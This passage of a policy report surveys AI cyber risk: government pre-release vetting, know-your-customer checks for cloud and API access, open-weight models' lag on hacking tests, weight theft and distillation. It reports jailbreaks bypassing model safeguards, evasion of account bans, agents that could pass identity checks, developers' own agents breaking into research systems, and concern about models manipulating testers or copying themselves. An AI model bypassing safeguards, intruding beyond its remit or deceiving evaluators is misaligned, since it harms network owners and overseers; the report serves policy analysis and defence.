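The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but wouldn't disclose the contents or who had seen them (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios reported that it planned to show the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Three people familiar with the policy said it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The NSA has a key role in the testing, and its deputy director wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

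In September a coalition from the left and right called for publication of the review framework. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

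At the end of September, the White House also obtained promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities centred on independent audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates that the commitment is morally rather than legally binding. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

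No US rule requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Developers volunteer for vetting on terms that are not public. The Commerce Department lifted its controls without publicly committing not to reimpose them, so it could send another letter like the one in June.

The EU has written its powers into a public law, the AI Act. Developers don't need permission to release a general-purpose model. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,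 whichever is higher. This process gives a developer more warning than Anthropic had in June, but it would probably be too slow to stop an attack already under way.

Britain relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic says AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Companies have also let AISI test models with the safeguards off, but it can't stop a release. Developers may show more to a tester that has no power to punish them, but they can also stop cooperating. The newest British pledges, the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, are ten broad principles for responsible development from a non-profit, the Ditchley Foundation (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). If the American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, Britain could lose early access to most of the models it wants to test.

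| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Voluntary vetting, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Developer tests the model and notifies the Commission | AISI tests by agreement |
| Power to stop a model | Export controls, on a disputed legal basis | Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | AISI has none |
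| Open-weight models | Reportedly exempt from vetting | Covered if they pose systemic risk | Tested if AISI can obtain them |

### Whether a pause before release is worth it

Officials grew worried in the spring, when Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that attackers could use. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive for the alarm but conceded that there was "some truth" to it (ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)). CSIS supports the 30-day review because the pause lets the government look for dangerous abilities before attackers can use them. It also wants the review to be as transparent as possible and to cover misaligned behaviour, such as a model manipulating its testers or copying itself to other servers.

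Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, criticised the June directive. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and concluded that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed any risk it showed. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, which included the Chinese Kimi K2.7, supports his conclusion.

This is a strong objection to the directive, because that report was its only known trigger. It is a weaker objection to reviewing models before release, because a new model may do things that no earlier one could, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. In June, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting after the launch and without agreed thresholds. An early review would avoid the first of these problems.

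Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that blocking single models can only be temporary. Other companies catch up, and early research suggested that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 might already match the leading American models in cybersecurity. Ji and Lohn would rather the government invested in defence. But a delay can still help if defenders use it to repair their systems and no equivalent model is already available for download.

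OpenAI accepted its 12-day restriction but said that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". Anthropic, by contrast, thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would also let the executive restrict a model temporarily, as long as the decision is disclosed and courts can review it. The think tank fears that secret approval would let a president favour one company or give one political party early access before an election. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under a secret framework.

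Better evidence could settle much of the disagreement. Testers could give the same attack tasks to a new model, with its safeguards on and then bypassed, and to the best models already available, including open-weight ones. If the new model does no better than the others, pausing its release protects nobody. Anthropic's comparison did this for a single report, which can't show what else the bypass might have let the model do. It would also help to know how many serious flaws defenders repair only because of a pause, and how often government testers find a danger the developer missed.

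Little about the government's reviews of models is likely to become public soon. The tests are classified, and officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The government could still publish how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took and what the developers changed as a result, without helping attackers.

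## Know-your-customer checks for cloud computing and API access

An attacker needs computers to run a model, whatever a government decides about its release. Cloud companies rent out chips that can run almost any software, including a downloaded model. AI companies and resellers sell API access to models. Both kinds of seller could verify their customers before and during service, as banks must by law under know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

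### From banks to computing

Egan and Heim (2023) modelled the scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* on American banking rules. Under these rules, a bank must identify each customer. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who hold at least 25% of it or have substantial control over it. The bank then rates each customer's risk, examines risky customers more closely, monitors accounts and reports suspicious activity to the Treasury.

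| Step | Bank | Cloud company | Seller of API access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Official documents | The same | The same |
| Beneficial owner | People behind a company | The same, plus anyone to whom the customer sublets chips | The same, plus a reseller's own customers |
| Purpose | Expected use of the account | The project and the computing it needs | Intended use of the model |
| Monitoring | Payments | Number and type of chips, hours, how the chips are linked | Requests and answers |
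| Reporting | Suspicious activity | Customers who fit a high-risk profile | Signs of an attack |
| Refusal | Decline or close the account | Decline, suspend or slow down | Decline, restrict or ban |

Cloud companies and sellers of API access differ most in what they can monitor. Cloud companies usually can't see what their customers' software does, and some offer "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible to look. They may be able to infer from how many chips a customer uses and how the chips are linked whether the customer is training a model or running one, but not whether the model is answering emails or breaking into a hospital's network. They therefore depend heavily on knowing who the customer is. Sellers of API access can read the requests, so identity checks mainly add context to what their misuse classifiers find.

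Most companies check very little about their customers unless they have to. According to the March 2026 report on highly autonomous agents (HACCAs), even the major cloud companies mainly verify that a customer can pay. Amazon, Microsoft and Google ask for a card or bank account, and may also ask businesses for a tax or registration number. OpenAI goes further, requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that want to use some advanced models through its API. AI companies' programmes for defenders have stricter checks, but the report found that identity checks on ordinary API customers were inconsistent across the industry.

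### The 2023 proposal and the 2024 draft rule

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require full checks only for customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total use without looking at the customer's data. They suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of projects would have reached that threshold in 2023, and their owners could afford to comply. Cloud companies would have reported customers who matched a risk profile set by the government, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

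In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule, based partly on an order about foreign hackers that President Trump had signed in January 2021. The text, as published by Justia (2024), would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreigners who opened or held accounts, however little computing they used. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that companies would have had to keep track of all their customers' identities but verify only the foreign ones. They would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers ran similar programmes. According to the National Law Review, the rule would also have let the department cut off certain foreigners or countries, and would have required companies to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

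The identity check would have done more against the attacks described here than reporting training runs, because it covered someone renting a single server. Its main weakness was that an attacker with a convincing American identity would have faced a lighter check. The technology think tank ITIF supported the aim but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

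The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, but the draft never became binding. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that cloud providers still had "no binding obligation to verify their customers". In January 2025 Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting of training runs. His own 2021 order appears to stand, since a March 2026 Federal Register notice (2026) lists it among the steps taken under the national emergency on hacking. The department could therefore probably revive the identity check without a new law.

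### What the law requires in December 2026

The newer American rules mostly concern Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that one such case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents and found that Shenzhen University had used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, November 2026) named Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, as suspected of selling Chinese companies the same kind of access.

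The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

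"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. A server with eight H100s can run many capable models but has only about 1% of the threshold performance. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their largest customers, but it hardly affects a criminal who rents one server.

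Two older American measures have similar limits. Under guidance from May 2025, summarised by the sanctions-research firm Kharon, cloud services for Chinese companies' AI models may need a licence if the seller knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip exports to China if the recipient runs "rigorous" KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote use.

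Congress has considered two bills that would go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). It would let the government extend export controls to the remote use of American technology when that use could seriously endanger national security (Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July (Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility*, 2026). In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. BIS could apparently act in November without this law because its rule attaches the condition to the chips rather than to their rental.

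The second bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by customers linked to America's adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Its sponsors say existing law stops these companies from giving customers' records or content to the government, so a company that suspects an attack may hesitate to report it. John Moolenaar, one of the sponsors, said the bill would require companies to verify users' identity, but the article describes only voluntary reporting. The reporting provision would not cover an attacker with no known link to a hostile state.

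The EU's AI Act doesn't require cloud companies to verify who rents their chips. The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covers cloud companies but deals with the security of their own systems. Its customer verification rules apply to domain name registration.

India has imposed a broader duty since 2022. Directions from CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, require data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership, and purpose in using the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. This covers most of what a bank would ask, and the duty applies to customers of any size.

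### Why a training threshold misses attackers

Egan and Heim excluded running trained models from their scheme. They acknowledged that weaker models already helped with some cyberattacks and suggested using other safeguards for those. By a rough calculation, an attack uses less computing power than a training threshold would catch.

A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. Parameters are the model's weights, "active" ones are those it uses for a given token, and a token is a short piece of text. Suppose that an attacker's model has 100 billion active parameters and processes 100 million tokens during an attack. That number of tokens would match the $168 cost of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range if the average price were $1.70 per million. The attack then takes:

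2 × 10¹¹ operations per token × 10⁸ tokens = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations

By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a million times as many. The table converts both into hours on an H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The assumed speed is 40% of that for training and 10% for running a model.

| Use | Operations | H100 chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training at GPT-4's scale | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million |
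| One attack | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 56 |
| One attack with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens | 2 × 10²¹ | 5,600 |
| A thousand attacks of the first size | 2 × 10²² | 56,000 |

The estimate leaves out the extra computation that long inputs require, which could multiply the figure for an attack several times, and the savings when a model reuses earlier calculations. Neither would close the gap of six orders of magnitude between one attack and the training threshold, and even a thousand attacks would use only a thousandth of that threshold.

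Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. Fifty-six chip-hours is one working day on a server with eight chips, or about $170 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. A shop whose chatbot processes 10 million tokens a day with the same model would use as much computing in ten days. The amount of computing therefore can't separate attackers from ordinary customers, so a scheme to register attackers has to check nearly everyone who rents AI chips or select customers by some other criterion.

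### Ways round the checks

Identity checks on every customer would still miss attackers who use stolen logins or API keys. Monitoring accounts after sign-up may help catch them, for example if a small shop's account suddenly rents AI chips in three countries.

Resellers put another company between the seller and the attacker. Bulletproof hosts rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints and police requests. According to an official advisory quoted in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, these hosts increasingly resell infrastructure stolen or leased from legitimate companies, which may not know about the resale. The 2024 draft would have made foreign resellers of American cloud services run their own checks. That could work with a careless reseller, but not with one whose customers pay it not to check who they are. In that case, the original seller would have to detect attacks coming from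 the rented machines and cut off the reseller.

Some customers will switch to providers that don't check them. When India introduced its 2022 rules, which also covered virtual private networks (VPNs, services that hide a user's location), several large VPN providers removed their servers from the country. An attacker refused by a large American cloud company can try a smaller or foreign one. Cloud computing has no equivalent of the international bodies that address this problem in banking. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards for banks and lists countries that fail to apply them, and financial intelligence units from 166 jurisdictions exchange information through the Egmont Group.

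Attackers can also divide their purchases among several companies. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies should share information to find such customers, but note that American competition law may restrict this. No cloud company checks a group that owns a server with a few AI chips, though somebody may have verified the buyer when the hardware was sold.

### AI agents as customers

Existing checks are designed for accounts opened by people. An agent with an email address and a working card number could probably pass a check that only verifies payment. Egan and Heim foresaw a related problem in 2023, a model that spreads like a worm and tries to obtain more computing power. They wanted sellers to verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that a person or company is answerable for the agent. An agent could still meet that requirement by using a real person's documents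 or a shell company (one that exists mainly on paper).

The March 2026 report recommends checks designed for agents. They would establish who deployed an agent, whether anybody has tampered with it and whether it is acting in its deployer's interest. Identifying the deployer resembles identifying a beneficial owner. The other two points are much harder to establish from outside, because a hijacked agent can present the same credentials as before.

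The report proposes extending these checks to payments. Banks and payment companies could allow only registered agents to open accounts, make payments above a certain amount, or convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. According to the report, decentralised platforms would probably escape such rules more easily. Larger platforms are more likely to comply, and they have more of the money and services an agent would want.

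A limit based on the size of a payment has much the same weakness as one based on training. American banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but $10,000 would pay for nearly 60 median GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy. An agent could also easily split a larger sum among many accounts. Registration would probably be most effective against a HACCA that has to pay for its own computing for months, but it would do little against an operation like GTG-1002, where people supplied the accounts.

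### The cost, and what banks have achieved

Full checks collect sensitive information. Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses, birth dates and government ID numbers of a customer company's key staff and owners. A cloud company that stores this information becomes a more attractive target for thieves. People with good reasons to hide their identity, such as dissidents, would find it harder to rent a server.

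Egan and Heim kept the burden low by limiting their scheme to a few very large customers. Checks that could catch attackers have to include small customers too. Such checks cost small cloud companies proportionally more, because these companies spread the cost of staff and software over fewer sales. Financial companies spent an estimated $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which has an interest in the subject because it sells compliance services. The worldwide figure is nearly half of the $600 billion that *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) gives for the entire cloud market, though that proposal still includes KYC rules. Cloud companies could afford a simple identity check for every customer, but they could hardly afford to copy the banks' whole system.

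Banking also shows that a duty achieves little unless regulators enforce it. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. Evasion also rose, as customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Congress made this splitting a crime, but regulators still struggle with shell companies that hide their owners.

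These figures count the reports banks file, and they are little evidence of how much crime the checks prevent. Egan and Heim don't estimate this effect, so the case for copying the system rests more on its maturity than on proven results. A bank's records can also help after a crime, because a verified name gives the police somebody to question. This may be the most dependable benefit that cloud checks could offer, since the cloud company doesn't have to recognise the attack as it happens.

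## Models that no provider controls

Someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented server may still have to meet the cloud company's requirements, but no model provider is involved. OpenAI and Anthropic can apply their safeguards only to requests that reach their own computers. Once a model's weights are on someone else's machine, the developer cannot read logs of its use or ban the user's account.

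### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to correct mistakes in every copy. After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to all users. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it and pass it on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk from releasing a highly cyber-capable model persistent and irreversible.

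The only safeguard that comes with a model's weights is its training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily. Attackers may not need to reverse it. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US testing centre, gave 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing exploits as an agent. Attackers can apparently get the model's help if they leave out their malicious purpose.

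Other open-weight models are no stricter. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, refused none, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still choose to screen their requests. Attackers who want privacy can run the model themselves, but the largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At four bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting three eight-chip servers would cost about $72 an hour at $3 per chip-hour. A criminal group can afford that for a day or two, and the cloud company would see only an ordinary rental.

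### How far open-weight models lag on cyber tasks

Evaluators measure the lag by finding the closed model whose results an open-weight model matches, then counting the months between the two. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. CAISI and AISI both measured the lag again in July 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on a comparison by the research organisation Epoch AI, based on an index of cyber tests. AISI added a new result in December.

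| Evaluation | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months |
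| AISI, December, newer cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Mythos 5 (June) | 4 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because people measure it from different dates. Mantell and Stewart count back from late October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for nearly two months. Measured from the model's release, the lag is four to six months, in line with AISI's range. The lag grows by a month every month until the next strong open-weight model appears. By October, the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch's index, against 160 for GLM-5.3.

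The estimated lag also depends on the test. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, while AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks. The evaluators also disagree on whether open-weight models are better at hacking than their general ability would suggest. CAISI's comparisons put GLM-5.2 six months behind in general ability but only four months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI finds that the general lag has averaged four months since January, which is shorter than its figure for cyber.

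A model that trails by only a few months can also be much less reliable. Kimi K3, released in July, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it reached only step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which the leading models did in about half of the 41 tasks.

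Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results for Doing Life, a small simulated company network. Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all, and neither completed Zero Energy. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they suggest similar ability. As in AISI's other tests, nobody was defending the networks.

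Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. A successful attack on the newer ranges cost about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker can therefore often make up for a less capable model's failures by trying many more times, at least where a failed attempt doesn't alert the victim.

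AISI thinks its July results slightly underestimate the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. Some other tests have a weakness that inflates scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and reviewed runs in which GLM-5.3 had found them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code memorised in training had contributed to roughly 80% of these successes. Irregular has seen the same in closed models, so the comparison between open and closed models may be less distorted than the absolute scores.

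### OpenAI's August warning and GLM-5.3

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that companies had released open-weight models whose cyber abilities were "only a few months behind the frontier" (*The Defender's Window*). All the 2026 cyber measurements support this estimate. Brockman expected another such model at the end of the month and thought it would significantly accelerate the threat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies that model as GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai was holding back for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

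Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from a single compromised application to other machines on the network, writing and repairing its own tools. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 also built working browser exploits for about $1,000 each from security fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users.

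Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits on their own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed competitors to GLM-5.3, so they have an interest in such findings, but Irregular and Epoch AI reached similar conclusions about the model's ability.

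GLM-5.3's effect on real attacks is harder to establish. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI models, argued a few weeks before the end of October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible harm. A wave of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software. Lambert largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted he was nervous about it.

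The wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because the people who find flaws are often defenders. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November is more relevant. It began in September, just after GLM-5.3 came out, and the NCSC partly blamed open models. That fits Brockman's prediction, but the NCSC published no figures separating attacks that used GLM-5.3 from those that used other models or resold access to closed ones.

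### Theft of a model's weights

A thief who steals the weights of a closed model doesn't have to wait four to seven months for an open-weight equivalent. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, describes 38 distinct methods of attack that a thief might use, and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each.

RAND's five security levels match these attackers. A developer at the first level, SL1, can probably stop amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and dishonest insiders, and SL5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND recommends measures such as keeping the weights in a few closely guarded places, letting very few people access them and making it hard to get data out. SecurityWeek noted in 2024 that, according to the study, current methods probably can't secure future models that have to interact with the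 internet. This is a problem for companies that sell access to their models over the internet.

Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model because its weights are much larger than its answers. Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so this example uses Kimi K3, which is 1.4 terabytes. A thief could copy that much in about 19 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would stretch the theft to 140 days and still allow about 2.5 billion tokens of text a day, at four bytes per token. A large provider's customers need far more text than that, so the provider would have to cap each group of machines separately. A patient thief could also hide the weights in ordinary traffic, so the cap mainly gives the security team more time to notice the theft.

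The leading companies' RAND security levels are hard to determine. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, as part of a security standard designed mainly to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers. Brockman describes OpenAI's use of AI code review, automated sorting of alerts and a constant search for ways to break in, but gives no RAND level. He also acknowledges that OpenAI's own agents broke into the company's research systems during the Hugging Face incident. Developers therefore have to treat their own agents as possible intruders too.

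RAND has since published a similar guide to protecting algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, and lists 44 methods of attack. It suggests that most frontier developers may already follow the practices needed for the lower levels. Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across an organisation. Someone who steals insights still has to train a model, but does not have to repeat the original research.

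### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also copy part of a closed model's ability by using it as a customer. In the usual form of distillation, the company trains its own model on the closed model's answers. It can also have the closed model grade its own model's work, then train its own model to get better grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges.

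On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies, among them Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes them as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the campaigns go back to at least late 2024 and collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies accept distillation in general as a legitimate technique, but object to the misuse of accounts and the evasion of providers' controls.

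Anthropic's account bans had little effect. New accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing in unrelated requests (Just Security). The largest campaign, by the Chinese company MiniMax, involved over 13 million exchanges. Spread across 20,000 accounts, that would be about 650 each, which looks like ordinary use. Anthropic instead looked for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods, related network addresses and synchronised activity. Some of its industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

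Nobody has shown how much hacking skill spreads through distillation. The campaigns that Anthropic described targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, which all help an attacking agent. But providers block many requests for exploits, so copiers probably collect few good examples of exploit development. This may be why Kimi K3 did so badly at it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation.

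CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each American model they distil. Better detection of distillation might therefore lengthen their lag, but is unlikely to make it permanent. Moonshot says it used far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Kimi K3.1 Pro than on its predecessor. If so, at least part of the improvement came from Moonshot's own training.

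### The dispute over open-weight releases

Supporters of restrictions point out that developers misjudge their own models. Brockman concedes that OpenAI underestimated the real-world hacking ability of its models before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could respond by tightening its safeguards, but a developer that makes the same mistake with an open-weight model cannot limit the damage afterwards.

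Open-weight models also have benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending details of its unpatched systems to an AI company, and can adapt it to its needs. Nobody can withdraw the hospital's copy, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight in June because of a government letter. Hugging Face used open-weight models when it responded to the July break-in. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

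Lambert adds that attackers need more than a capable model to cause harm. An attacker with a browser exploit, for example, still has to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. He expected open-weight models to speed up existing trends without causing a sudden break, and he thinks they help to balance attackers and defenders. But defenders also need more than a model, above all engineers to install the repairs, which weakens his claim about balance.

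Delaying the public release of the few models most capable at hacking by several months would preserve most of the benefits of openness, but it would be difficult to get anyone to impose the delay. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are in China, and Ji and Lohn write in CyberScoop that control is nearly impossible while foreign companies race to release stronger models publicly. An American rule would bind Meta, which recently released one open-weight model and plans to release the weights of its flagship, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. Attackers would then use the Chinese models, and American defenders would have fewer alternatives to closed models.

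Developers can take some precautions voluntarily. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which was short compared with the months that defenders need. Moonshot went further and, as Maier reports, reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. This is sensible in principle because users can't switch on an ability that the model lacks, although they might restore it with further training. Yet the reduced model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. Either the reduction was modest, or attacks on such networks depend more on other skills, such as finding passwords and moving between machines.

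### Whether access limits last

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that controlled access to models, export controls on AI hardware and limits on distributing models may slow the spread of hacking ability and gain time, but are "unlikely to be durable" because technology spreads so quickly around the world.

| Ability | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Interval |
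| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts | Mythos Preview, April | Kimi K3, July | 3 months |
| Mythos 5's level on AISI's newer ranges | Mythos 5, June | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November | 5 months |
| Getting through Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, September | None by early December | At least 3 months |

The judgement that limits on access don't last is well supported. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but within months anyone could download a roughly similar model. If the usual lag applies to Zero Energy, an open-weight model will get through it between January and April 2027. According to Martin, the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

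It is less clear how much time the restrictions added. Z.ai and Moonshot would have needed months to train their models even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everybody, so the restrictions don't account for the whole interval. They did keep ordinary criminals from using Mythos through their own accounts in the meantime, and may have made the model harder to distil.

The limits also have to start again with each new model. AISI's December results suggest that the gap has broadly held, so defenders with early access may keep getting a head start of around five months. In that time they have to find and fix the flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to exploit.

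## Finding and repairing software flaws first

Repairing a software flaw protects a machine only once the repaired version is running on it. After that, exploits for that flaw fail on the machine, whichever model the attacker uses.

### From discovery to installation

A flaw in widely used software usually goes through six steps on the way to a repair.

1. Someone discovers code that looks unsafe.
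2. Someone confirms the flaw by reproducing it, checking that an attacker could reach it and judging how serious it is.
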